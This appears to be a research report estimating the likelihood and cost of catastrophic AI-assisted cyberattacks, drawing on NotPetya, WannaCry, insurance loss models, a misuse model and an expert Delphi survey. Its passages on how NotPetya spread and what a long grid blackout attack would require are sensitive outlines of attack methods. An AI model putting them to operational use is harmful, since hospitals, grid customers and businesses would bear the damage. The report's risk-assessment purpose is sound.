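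About 3 in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients normally die in hospital. Among those already there when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died. If a larger attack also caused one extra death per 100 patients, it would have to affect a little over 5,000 such patients to exceed the Californian figure, or about 26 hospitals with 200 patients each. Criminals could plausibly disrupt that many hospitals at once by attacking a shared supplier. To kill 2,000 people, roughly where OpenAI's threshold begins, an attack would have to affect about 200,000 such patients, or 1,000 hospitals.

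These numbers are rough, and the WannaCry worm is a reason to doubt them. It disrupted dozens of English hospital trusts in 2017, but *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no increase in deaths. Most of the disruption lasted less than a week, and a study like this could miss a small number of deaths. A longer outage could be worse, especially if neighbouring hospitals were also affected and couldn't take patients.

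### What a long blackout would require

A blackout across a whole region could endanger far more people than an attack on hospitals alone. It would affect heating, water pumps, phones and home medical equipment. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel deliveries in a long blackout.

Past blackouts give some idea of how many people an attack on the grid might kill, even though hackers did not cause them. The 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada affected about 50 million people, most of whom had power again within two days. One study estimated that it caused about 90 deaths in New York City. In February 2021, a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, many of them for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, mostly from the cold. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, parts of the island had no power for months, and researchers estimated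 nearly 3,000 excess deaths over about six months. The storms themselves, rather than the loss of power, caused some of the deaths in Texas and Puerto Rico.

These cases suggest that a blackout of a few days could cause more casualties than the Californian figure, particularly in very cold or hot weather. Millions of people would probably have to lose power for weeks before deaths reached the thousands.

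To cause a widespread, lasting blackout, an attacker would have to do much more than open some circuit breakers. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any one large power station or line, so the attacker would need to disable several important sites at about the same time. They would also have to keep operators from restoring power, either by attacking repeatedly or by damaging equipment that is hard to replace, such as large transformers, which manufacturers build to order and can take more than a year to deliver. Protective devices are supposed to disconnect a transformer before it suffers serious damage, so the attacker would have to defeat those too, at many sites.

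AI could help most with preparing attacks on many sites at once, which used to require a large team of specialists. It would help less with bypassing protective devices that aren't connected to a network, or with rehearsing on the actual equipment. A state is still the most likely attacker, because it can pay for the preparation and may have a military reason to cut an enemy's power.

Russia has had such a reason in Ukraine since 2022. It has years of practice hacking Ukraine's grid, but the longest and most widespread blackouts it has caused there have come from missiles and drones. This suggests that it is very difficult to cause a long blackout by hacking alone. The evidence is not conclusive, because a country already at war may find missiles more reliable, and most of the evidence predates the strongest AI models.

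## What past cyberattacks have cost

No recorded cyberattack has caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The largest loss in the main public database is about $73 billion, and that estimate is doubtful. The best-documented large attack is NotPetya, a Russian worm that caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017. That is ten times California's $1 billion threshold but a twentieth of $200 billion, roughly where OpenAI's threshold begins.

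### NotPetya

The NotPetya worm got into companies through M.E.Doc, a program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. According to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, reportedly stole a password from an employee of the program's maker. They took over a server that nobody had updated for four years and hid back doors in M.E.Doc's updates, which customers installed. On June 27, 2017, the hackers used the back doors to release the worm.

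NotPetya spread inside a company's network in two ways. It used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked, to take over Windows computers that lacked a recent patch. It also used a tool called Mimikatz to pull passwords out of an infected computer's memory, then logged in to other machines with them. This second method worked even on fully patched computers, so one unpatched machine could expose a whole network. NotPetya encrypted data and demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their files because the attackers had kept no record of the decryption keys.

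The Danish shipping company Maersk, which ran nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had M.E.Doc installed on a computer in Odessa. The worm spread from there to Maersk's offices around the world within minutes and stopped work at 17 of its 76 ports. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the company's global network.

Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but none of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that kept track of who could use what on the network. The company had expected to restore any that failed from the others, but NotPetya wiped all but one at the same time. The remaining one was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so one employee carried it to Nigeria and another flew it to Britain.

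As many as 600 people at a time worked on Maersk's recovery. They rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months. Meanwhile, staff took orders over WhatsApp and kept records on paper, and the company lost only about 20% of its shipping volume. Maersk estimated the cost at $250 million to $300 million, which some of its staff thought was too low.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) adds up the losses that eight listed companies reported. They total $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck and $400 million at FedEx. The paper then compares the victims' customers with similar companies that used other suppliers, and estimates that the customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the direct loss. Customers with at least five suppliers in the victim's industry lost no profit. Those that did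 lose money used savings and bank credit to keep investing and paying staff, and the study found no effect on their own customers.

Together these losses come to $9.1 billion, close to the White House's estimate of $10 billion for the whole attack. But the study left out companies in Ukraine and Russia, as well as hospitals, government agencies and private firms, so the true total may be well above $10 billion. The estimate of customers' losses is also rough. The study's first draft put it at $15 billion, according to *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020). Competitors may have gained some of the profit that customers lost, which would make the cost to the economy smaller.

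NotPetya stopped spreading mainly because it ran out of computers it could reach. Kryptos Logic's *Petya, Dead but Still Dancing* (2017) explains that it had no off switch but, unlike some worms, did not scan the open internet for new victims. It could spread between companies only where their networks were linked. According to Security MEA, Microsoft concluded that NotPetya's creators had probably limited it on purpose, because it had only a short time to spread before it restarted the infected computer. More than 70% of the affected machines were in Ukraine.

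### WannaCry

Six weeks earlier, a worm called WannaCry had used EternalBlue to spread across the open internet. The attack began on May 12, 2017, and hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). WannaCry was programmed to stop if a particular web address existed, and that evening Marcus Hutchins registered the address. The National Audit Office says the attack could have caused more disruption without this kill switch. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated the damage at $4 billion.

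NotPetya cost more than twice as much, although Microsoft found it was less widespread. The number of infected computers is therefore a poor guide to cost. NotPetya shut down the entire networks of several very large companies and permanently destroyed their data.

WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March 2017, so neither worm needed a zero-day. Kryptos Logic warned at the time that NotPetya was a prelude to what attackers could do with unknown flaws.

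### Johansmeyer's database

Two worms are too few to show how large cyber losses usually are. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, has compiled loss estimates for all the large events he could find since 1998. An event counts if it had a significant number of victims and cost at least $800 million, adjusted for inflation at 3% a year. Johansmeyer chose $800 million rather than $1 billion because the lower threshold added two events to a short list.

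The second rule excludes attacks on single companies, such as the $1.4 billion breach of the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and would also exclude the October 2026 theft from Binance. The rule suits a study of correlated loss, but the database therefore does not measure the total cost of cyberattacks. It also includes an event that was not an attack, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in 2024.

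Johansmeyer has published several versions of the total.

| Version | Events | Total | Average per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, in 2023 dollars | 21 | $310.4 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Update for 1998 to 2024 | 25 | $326.4 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 2026 journal article, in 2025 dollars | 24 | About $356 billion | $14.8 billion |

Johansmeyer's update, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, added four small events from 2023 and 2024, which lowered the average. It gives their combined cost as "$810 billion" in one sentence, an obvious misprint for $8–10 billion, and as $5.7 billion in another. The total of $326.4 billion uses the lower figure.

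The journal article, Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, lists one event fewer than the update implies and doesn't explain why. Its listed losses add up to the $356 billion total. Much of the increase comes from inflation adjustments, which seem to include one year too many for the older losses. NotPetya rises from $11.9 billion in 2023 dollars to $13 billion in 2025 dollars, which requires three years of 3% inflation rather than two. These adjustments probably account for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase, and revised estimates for the rest. A summary table in the same article adds up to $378 billion because most of its entries are about 6% higher than the list supports, as if they included two more years of inflation.

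The quality of the estimates matters more than these slips. Johansmeyer found 93 estimates in 20 sources, many of which were popular "worst viruses ever" articles that give no method. The two largest events are SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, both worms that spread by email, at about $73 billion each. Johansmeyer chose those figures largely because they agreed with those of mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. The FBI estimated that the 1999 Melissa virus cost $80 million, but Johansmeyer set that figure aside as an outlier and used $1.3 billion. The only source for the 1998 Chernobyl virus gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he picked $1 billion.

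The journal article ranks NotPetya only tenth, but the White House called it the costliest cyberattack in history (Fortune, 2018). Which is right depends on whether the estimates from the early 2000s are badly inflated. If they are, NotPetya may well be the costliest.

Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the cost of attacks by states at $40 billion over 26 years. It gives no breakdown, but three events in the journal article add up to $39.9 billion: Yaha at $21.7 billion, NotPetya at $13 billion and WannaCry at $5.2 billion. Yaha arose from the conflict between India and Pakistan in 2002 and 2003, and its cost rests on a single estimate. Without Yaha, the total is about $18 billion.

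### How close history has come to the thresholds

By the journal article's figures, 20 of the 24 events cost more than $1 billion. Much of that cost came from lost work, which may not count as property damage under California's law, but losses of that size have clearly happened before.

No event has come close to costing $200 billion. A loss that large would equal about 15 average events at $13.1 billion each, or 20 NotPetyas at the original $10 billion (about 15 after adjusting for inflation). Even SoBig would have had to cost 2.7 times as much to reach $200 billion.

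Yearly totals come closer to $200 billion. Cyberattacks cost about $132 billion in 2003, the worst year, and about $206 billion in 2003 and 2004 combined. They may therefore have passed $200 billion over two years once already, but only if we trust the least reliable numbers in the database.

### Why natural disasters cost more

Johansmeyer argues that these losses are manageable because societies regularly absorb much larger ones from natural disasters. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a set of slides from January 2026, puts the cost of natural disasters in 2024 at $635.8 billion. This figure is probably wrong. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, estimated $320 billion (Insurance Journal, *Insured Losses From Natural Disasters Hit $140B*, 2025), and its competitor Swiss Re estimated about $310 billion (Lacour, *Climate disasters drive unusually high losses in 2024*, 2025).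 Johansmeyer's own journal article uses $320 billion, and a 2025 interview gives $318 billion. Since $635.8 billion is almost exactly twice $318 billion, the slides may have counted every loss twice.

The correction from $635.8 billion to $320 billion weakens the comparison slightly, because it means the disasters of 2024 cost a little less than all the cyber events since 1998, not far more. But Johansmeyer (2024) writes in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* that natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion from 1998 to 2021, nearly 14 times as much as the cyber events.

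Johansmeyer thinks this is because people can usually reverse the damage from a cyberattack. When Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana in 2021, it destroyed more than 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers, and 1.1 million people had no electricity for more than a week. Crews had to replace each broken pole. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, the equipment still worked and the power was back within hours. A worm can reach many more countries than a hurricane, but he thinks the ease of repair limits how much it can cost.

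NotPetya mostly supports this. Maersk's ships and cranes were undamaged, and the company kept most of its business going by hand. Johansmeyer also says the stock market did not respond to the attack. That can be true only of the market as a whole, because Crosignani and colleagues found that the victims' shares fell by about 5% when the companies disclosed their losses.

But nobody could unscramble the files. Maersk recovered because it had backups, hundreds of specialists and a lucky power cut in Ghana. If 1,000 companies each needed 600 specialists in the same week, they would need 600,000, and many companies would have to wait. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Bad decisions have consequences*, acknowledges that recovery also depends on insurance capital, and warns that natural disasters could use it up. Whether the damage can be reversed therefore depends partly on how many victims need help at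 once. The argument also doesn't cover attacks that destroy equipment such as large transformers, although these have been rare.

### How far the past is a guide to the future

Johansmeyer expects future losses to stay manageable too. When people warn him about "the Big One", he answers that it would have to be almost unimaginably larger than anything so far, and that it may already have happened in 2003 or 2004. He also notes that no event since 2009 has reached the average. He sells some cyber reinsurance and believes exaggerated fears keep capital out of that market, which may incline him towards this view, but his argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

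The 24 events in the journal article are too few to show how bad the worst case could be, particularly when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few events are many times larger than the typical one and account for much of the total. The median event cost about $5 billion and the largest about 15 times as much. The two largest make up 41% of the total, and the 12 smallest make up 7%. A single new loss of $200 billion would raise the average from $14.8 billion to about $22 billion.

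Rough estimates of the chance of a $208 billion event depend heavily on how quickly events become rarer as costs rise. Ten events cost at least $13 billion, four at least $26 billion, and two at least $52 billion, so the number roughly halves each time the cost doubles. If that pattern continued through the four doublings from $13 billion to $208 billion, we would expect about 0.6 events at least that costly in 27 years, or one every 43 years, which is about a 7% chance in any three years. If the number instead fell to a third with each doubling, we would expect one about every 220 years, or about a 1.4% chance in any three years.

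The estimate also depends on which years we use. From 2009 to 2024, only NotPetya reached $13 billion. If we start from that rate and again halve it each time the cost doubles, we get one $208 billion event about every 250 years, or about a 1% chance in three years. Estimates from the same database can therefore range from about 1% to 7%, before any allowance for AI. If Johansmeyer is right that reversibility limits the damage, the true chance could be below this range.

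The rough early estimates could be too high or too low. Johansmeyer replies that if they are too high, cyber losses are even smaller compared with natural disasters than they appear. That is a good answer to the charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't address costs that the estimates miss. For NotPetya, he excluded the research organisation RAND's range of $3 billion to $57 billion as too extreme. If the top of that range were right, four attacks like NotPetya would cost more than $200 billion.

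The decline since the early 2000s is less reassuring because we don't know its cause. The journal article suggests that security has improved as the internet has matured, but Johansmeyer's slides list the reason for the decline and whether it can last as open questions. Better security is probably part of the explanation, but criminals may also have lost interest in worms that bring in no money. If so, the decline is stronger evidence of a change in attackers' aims than of a limit on the damage they could do.

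Attackers may also have held back. Johansmeyer himself says that fear of worst-case outcomes has led to considerable restraint in the use of cyberattacks. States have good reason for restraint, since NotPetya also hit the Russian companies Rosneft and Gazprom. AI leaves that reason in place but could give destructive tools to people who care less about the consequences. Past losses come largely from attackers who wanted money or attention, or who had a limited military aim, so those losses are weak evidence of the harm someone could cause if they wanted to do as much damage as possible.

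Skilled attackers were also scarce. NotPetya combined a stolen American exploit with the work of a military intelligence agency. Every event in the database took place by 2024, before AI agents had run any known large attack. Max Smeets, a political scientist cited in the journal article, argues that cyber weapons quickly lose their ability to do harm. This limits attackers less if a model can find a new flaw soon after defenders fix the old one.

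In *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, 2025), the interviewer asked whether attackers' growing capabilities and society's growing dependence on computers had changed the threat. Johansmeyer expected losses to grow along with the value of online business, but said that the reversibility of cyber damage still seemed to limit the harm from any single large event. Reversibility is his strongest reply because it doesn't depend on attackers remaining unskilled. A company with good backups can restore its data whether a person or a model wrote the worm. But if AI lets attackers hit more companies at once, or hit them again while they are rebuilding, each recovery will take longer and cost more.

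## What loss models and expert estimates say

Analysts have to estimate the chance of a $200 billion cyberattack without a past example. Insurers imagine a particular attack and work out what it would cost. Risk researchers break common crimes into steps and ask how much AI would help with each. Others survey experts, and one large panel put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks by late 2030 at 21%. That figure is the closest to a direct estimate, but it also covers biological weapons, so it is probably too high for cyberattacks alone.

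### Insurers' scenarios

An insurer can cope with a thousand unrelated claims a year because it can predict roughly how many to expect and price for them, but a thousand claims from one attack could bankrupt it. Insurers call this kind of correlated loss "aggregation". Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, tried to measure it with the risk-modelling firm Cyence in *Counting the cost* (2017).

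*Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (2017), from Lloyd's, estimates the losses from two hypothetical attacks. The estimate is $53 billion if hackers take down a cloud provider, a company that rents computing power and storage to many other businesses, and $28.7 billion if they attack operating systems that businesses around the world use.

The $53 billion figure is the average cost of one extreme outage, assuming the attack succeeds. Out-Law News' *Cost of 'extreme' cyber attack could hit $121 billion, says Lloyd's* gives a range of $15 billion to $121 billion. The cost depends on which organisations lose service and for how long, according to techpartner.news' *Counting the cost of a global cyber attack on public cloud*. The New Economy's *How much does a cyberattack cost?* gives a figure of $4.6 billion, which seems to be for a milder outage. The highest estimate,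 $121 billion, is below OpenAI's threshold, but the $53 billion average is 53 times California's.

These numbers are based on little data. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017) quotes Lloyd's chief executive, Inga Beale, on the difficulty of understanding how cyber losses build up in a big event. The same article puts the cost of the WannaCry worm at $8 billion, twice Cyence's estimate, so analysts disagreed even about an attack that had just happened.

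Lloyd's then commissioned a second cloud study from another modeller, AIR Worldwide. AIR used records of which businesses depended on which suppliers, rather than assuming that each provider's customers matched its market share. Lloyd's says the study covered 12.4 million American businesses. It estimated that losing a top provider would cost the US economy $15 billion. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so this scales up to about $60 billion worldwide, close to the earlier average. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because American companies rely on the cloud more than most. Businesses everywhere depend on it more now than they did then, so a similar outage would probably cost more today.

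CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes a later scenario that Lloyd's developed with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. A highly sophisticated attack hits several financial organisations at once, disrupting payments and business around the world. Lloyd's puts the loss at $3.5 trillion, about 66 times the average for the cloud outage.

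Much of that gap may come from what the figures measure. The $3.5 trillion is the output the world would lose over five years. It is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Since the average is so close to the bottom of the range, the worst version can have a weight of at most about 9%. The weights reflect how bad the attack would be if it happened, so they don't measure how likely it is.

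| Scenario | Loss | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system attack (2017) | $28.7 billion | Average for one event |
| Cloud outage (2017) | $53 billion, with a range of $15 billion to $121 billion | Average for one extreme event |
| Cloud outage, United States only | $15 billion | One event |
| Payments attack | $3.5 trillion, with a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion | Five years of lost output, weighted across three severities |

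If the payments scenario is realistic, a single attack could far exceed OpenAI's threshold. Finextra reports that the United States alone would lose $1.1 trillion. But the total loss of $3.5 trillion is hard to explain without a very slow recovery, because it equals about ten days of the entire world's output. The output figure comes from the pandemic estimate in the same series (Lloyd's, 2024), whose percentages imply that the world produces about $650 trillion in five years.

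A few days of failed card payments would not cost that much, because people would postpone most purchases rather than cancel them. The loss presumably comes from a much longer disruption, or from a fall in confidence that reduces investment for years. If Johansmeyer is right that people can usually reverse cyber damage, this scenario is therefore particularly doubtful.

### How AI enters insurers' models

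The Lloyd's scenarios don't depend on whether the attackers use AI. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, considered AI directly in *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), published shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The paper describes how much worse a year could be than insurers plan for.

CyberCube's model gives a 25% chance that the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, will rise by at least 10 points in a 12-month policy period. It gives a 10% chance of a rise of at least 20 points and a chance in the low single digits of at least 30 points. For an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and expects to pay $50 million in claims, a 20-point rise means paying $70 million.

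A 30-point rise is not a catastrophe in the sense used here. Insurers worldwide collect very roughly $15 billion a year in cyber premiums, so the rise would add about $4.5 billion in claims. The total damage would be larger, because many victims have little or no insurance. According to CyberCube, American insurers' loss ratios also rose by 30 points on average in 2019, when criminal groups began renting out ransomware on a large scale.

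CyberCube's probabilities also predate any measured effect of Mythos Preview. They come from assumptions already in its catastrophe model, and the company called Mythos Preview a good reason to review them. The model has a "High" setting for periods when attacks become easier or attackers become less inhibited, and CyberCube thinks both may now be true. It expects better defences to offset some of the danger, but does not know how much.

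Insurers currently treat AI as a "force multiplier" for familiar attacks, according to Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks*. CyberCube thinks this approach may miss a new kind of correlated loss. If thousands of businesses come to rely on the same AI model or the same few suppliers of computing power, a single failure could stop them all at once. An attacker could cause such a failure without using any AI.

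CyberCube also argues that how much a business loses while its systems are down may depend more on recovery than on prevention. If AI lets attackers do damage before anyone notices them, a company with good backups could lose less than one that spent the same money on keeping intruders out.

### A model of everyday misuse

AI companies usually test whether a model has a dangerous skill, but a test score alone isn't enough to predict how much harm criminals will do with the model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to use test scores to estimate that harm in money. Several of them work at SaferAI, a research group that studies how to measure AI risks.

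The paper covers nine scenarios and grades the attackers from OC1, an amateur, to OC5, the top unit of a leading state.

| Attackers | Attacks in the model |
|---|---|
| OC1: one amateur | Phishing and altered invoices |
| OC2: one to three people | Data theft with bought passwords; stealing passwords for sale |
| OC3: a gang of about ten | Flooding websites with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
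| OC4: a highly capable institution | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5: a leading state's top unit | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. Multiplying these gives the expected annual loss. They first did this for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.

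The paper gives a detailed model of ransomware attacks on small firms. It assumes about 700 criminal groups and individuals who attack with ransomware supplied by others. About 200 of these are gangs of the right size, 80 of those gangs attack small firms, and 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt the victim's data. About 29% of the 32 get in by exploiting software flaws, which leaves roughly ten gangs that each attempt about 200 attacks a year.

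To succeed, a gang has to complete every step of the attack. Murray and colleagues estimate that it has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running its software, a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges, and so on. Each step has at least a 50% chance of working, but the chance that all of them work is only 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than ransom.

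The expected loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year from 128 successful attacks. The inputs are very uncertain. The paper's estimate of the number of gangs ranges from 1 to 40, which alone would change the total from about $10 million to about $410 million.

Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI would change each quantity. They used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses flaws from real software. For each of a series of increasingly difficult tasks, they asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI that could solve it. The experts gave a range for each quantity, such as the number of gangs and how often an attack would succeed.

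Nine human experts made these estimates for the scenario with small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the other estimates by playing five kinds of security specialist. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then drew many random combinations from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total loss.

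In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios. The expected loss fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, but these decreases may reflect the method rather than a real effect. Claude predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and its ranges tended to be narrower than the original ones, which removed some of the very costly outcomes from the average.

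For ransomware against small firms, Claude's estimates gave a most likely loss of $103 million a year with the best AI available at the time, and $196 million with an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The $103 million figure isn't comparable with the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a simulated range, while the baseline comes from a simple multiplication. The simulated ranges are very wide. With the stronger AI, the middle 90% of results run from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

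The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large, and it isn't obvious which estimates to trust. Claude's answers were close to the experts' for the chance that each step succeeds, but up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of gangs. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower for a world with AI.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't respond, which makes the estimates too high. But their "best AI" is more than a year old, which probably makes the estimates too low. The figures for an AI that can solve the hardest tasks may be the better guide to the strongest current models.

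A more basic limitation is that the model measures the average yearly loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a few rare attacks may cause much of the total damage, and that experts are bad at allowing for such attacks when they estimate an average. Even the $2.9 billion at the top of the range would come from a thousand or more separate attacks on small firms. None of the nine scenarios involves a self-spreading worm or an attack on thousands of companies through a shared supplier. The closest to a catastrophe is the sabotage of a large electricity company, which cuts power to about a million customers and causes billions of dollars in direct losses.

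### More crime without a larger disaster

The same formula, with invented numbers, shows how AI could multiply the yearly total without making any attack larger. Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 50 attacks a year, 4% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. Now suppose AI brings in new gangs and makes every gang faster and more successful, but doesn't change the damage from each successful attack.

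| | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 50 | 4% | $1 million | $200 million |
| With AI | 150 | 100 | 8% | $1 million | $1.2 billion |

The yearly loss is six times as large and now exceeds $1 billion, but the worst single attack still costs $1 million. The total is also predictable. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, about 1,100 to 1,300 will succeed in nearly every year, so an insurer could cover the increase by raising its prices.

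Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a correlated loss, in which someone attacks a software supplier and disables 20,000 of its customers at once. Each customer loses $2 million rather than $1 million, because recovery takes longer. The attack would cost $40 billion, but at a 1% chance it adds only $400 million to the expected yearly loss. This raises the average by a third and makes the worst single event 40,000 times as large.

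If AI raised the chance of that attack from 1% to 5% a year, it would add $2 billion to the average yearly loss, more than all the ordinary attacks cause together. Even so, there would be a 77% chance of no such attack in five years.

Catastrophic risk depends mainly on how much AI raises the chance of a successful attack on something that many organisations share. AI's help with phishing or small-scale ransomware matters much less, unless it also helps attackers get into a shared supplier.

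### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. 79% of the experts completed all three rounds.

The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial loss.

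One of the risks covered cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. The 84 experts who claimed knowledge of this area gave it a 21.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as they were (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). Their estimate was 12% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Of all the experts, 26.8% named this risk among their three greatest concerns, more than named any other.

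The 21% estimate covers biological and autonomous weapons as well as cyberattacks. The experts' categories also don't match OpenAI's threshold. A cyberattack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition but would be only "severe" on the survey's scale. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, such as the $53 billion from the average Lloyd's cloud outage.

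Some criteria for the top level are much easier to meet than others. The scale's example of catastrophic damage to infrastructure is "multiple countries without power". Read literally, that would include the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which ended within a day for most people. However, the level's description as a continental or global collapse suggests something much worse.

At least one expert seems to have used the scale differently from the others, writing that AI-assisted cyberattacks already exceeded the catastrophic level of "$20b per year". The scale set that level at $100 billion for a single disaster, not a yearly total. The same expert compared cyberattacks to earthquakes, which do serious damage but can be prepared for and recovered from.

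The experts' figures may also be too high in general. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030, though Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated. Still, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance even with mitigation, which suggests that some of them assigned a few percentage points to the top severity level regardless of the risk.

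The experts were specialists in AI risk, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They cite forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But those estimates were for events that would kill around 800 million people, so we can infer almost nothing from them about the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack.

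### Whether the estimates support one another

A 21% chance over five years is about 13% over three years if the risk stays constant. By comparison, the extrapolations from losses in Johansmeyer's database that gave a 1% to 7% chance of a $208 billion event in three years give about a 2% to 13% chance of an event half that size, without accounting for AI.

The top of that range matches the experts' figure, but probably by coincidence. The experts were also considering weapons and several kinds of harm that the database doesn't cover. The 13% from the database depends heavily on the doubtful estimates for SoBig and MyDoom and would be lower without them. I expect a careful estimate for cyberattacks alone would fall well below 21%.

 

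The estimates are also less independent than they look. Malcolm Murray, who led the work on the misuse model, also co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of its authors took part as experts. Both projects relied mainly on judgements from late 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so any mistake about the pace of progress that was common among specialists then could affect both. Claude's simulated experts don't remove this risk, because Claude learned from much of the same published writing that human experts read. Among the insurance estimates, Lloyd's was behind both cloud studies, and Cyence produced estimates for both the hypothetical cloud outage and the WannaCry attack.

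Estimates that differ often don't conflict, because they measure different things. Lloyd's $53 billion is the cost of an attack, assuming it succeeds, while Murray and colleagues' $196 million is a yearly total for one kind of crime. Multiplying a Lloyd's loss by the Delphi probability would not give a meaningful expected loss, because the experts were not estimating the chance of the attack in Lloyd's scenario.

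*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change. For cyberattacks, the largest gap in knowledge is how much a model's skill changes the chance of a very large event. If AI made a successful attack on a cloud provider five times as likely but changed nothing else, the outage would still cost about $53 billion. AI could also raise that cost, for instance by helping the attackers break in again while the provider was restoring service. To estimate either effect, researchers would need to know how well current models perform against a large provider's security staff and how quickly its customers could recover.

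## Whether defence keeps pace

Defenders now use AI to find thousands of software flaws, but they fix them much more slowly than they find them, and attackers can use any that remain unfixed. Large software companies are in the best position to keep up. Hospitals, utilities and factories with old equipment patch slowly or not at all, and attacks on them are the most likely to hurt people.

### The patching race

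After someone reports a software flaw, the developer has to write a patch and customers have to install it. Once the patch is released, attackers can use it to build an exploit that works on machines that haven't been updated. The damage they can do depends partly on how many machines are still unpatched when the exploit is ready.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers patch half of the remaining machines every 30 days. The share still unpatched after *t* days is then 0.5 to the power of *t*/30. An exploit that takes 30 days to build works on 50% of the machines, one that takes five days works on 89%, and one that takes a day works on 98%. The last column shows the result if customers patch half of the remaining machines every five days instead.

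| Time to build the exploit | Still open, if half are patched every 30 days | Still open, if half are patched every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 2% |
| 5 days | 89% | 50% |
| 1 day | 98% | 87% |

Faster patching cuts the share of vulnerable machines from 98% to 87% on the first day, and from 50% to 2% after 30 days. It is therefore a good defence against a gang that works through its victims over several weeks, but a poor one against a worm that spreads in hours, and no defence against a zero-day, for which no patch exists yet.

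Attackers seem to be getting faster. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The figures come from a website that tracks 3,529 exploited flaws.

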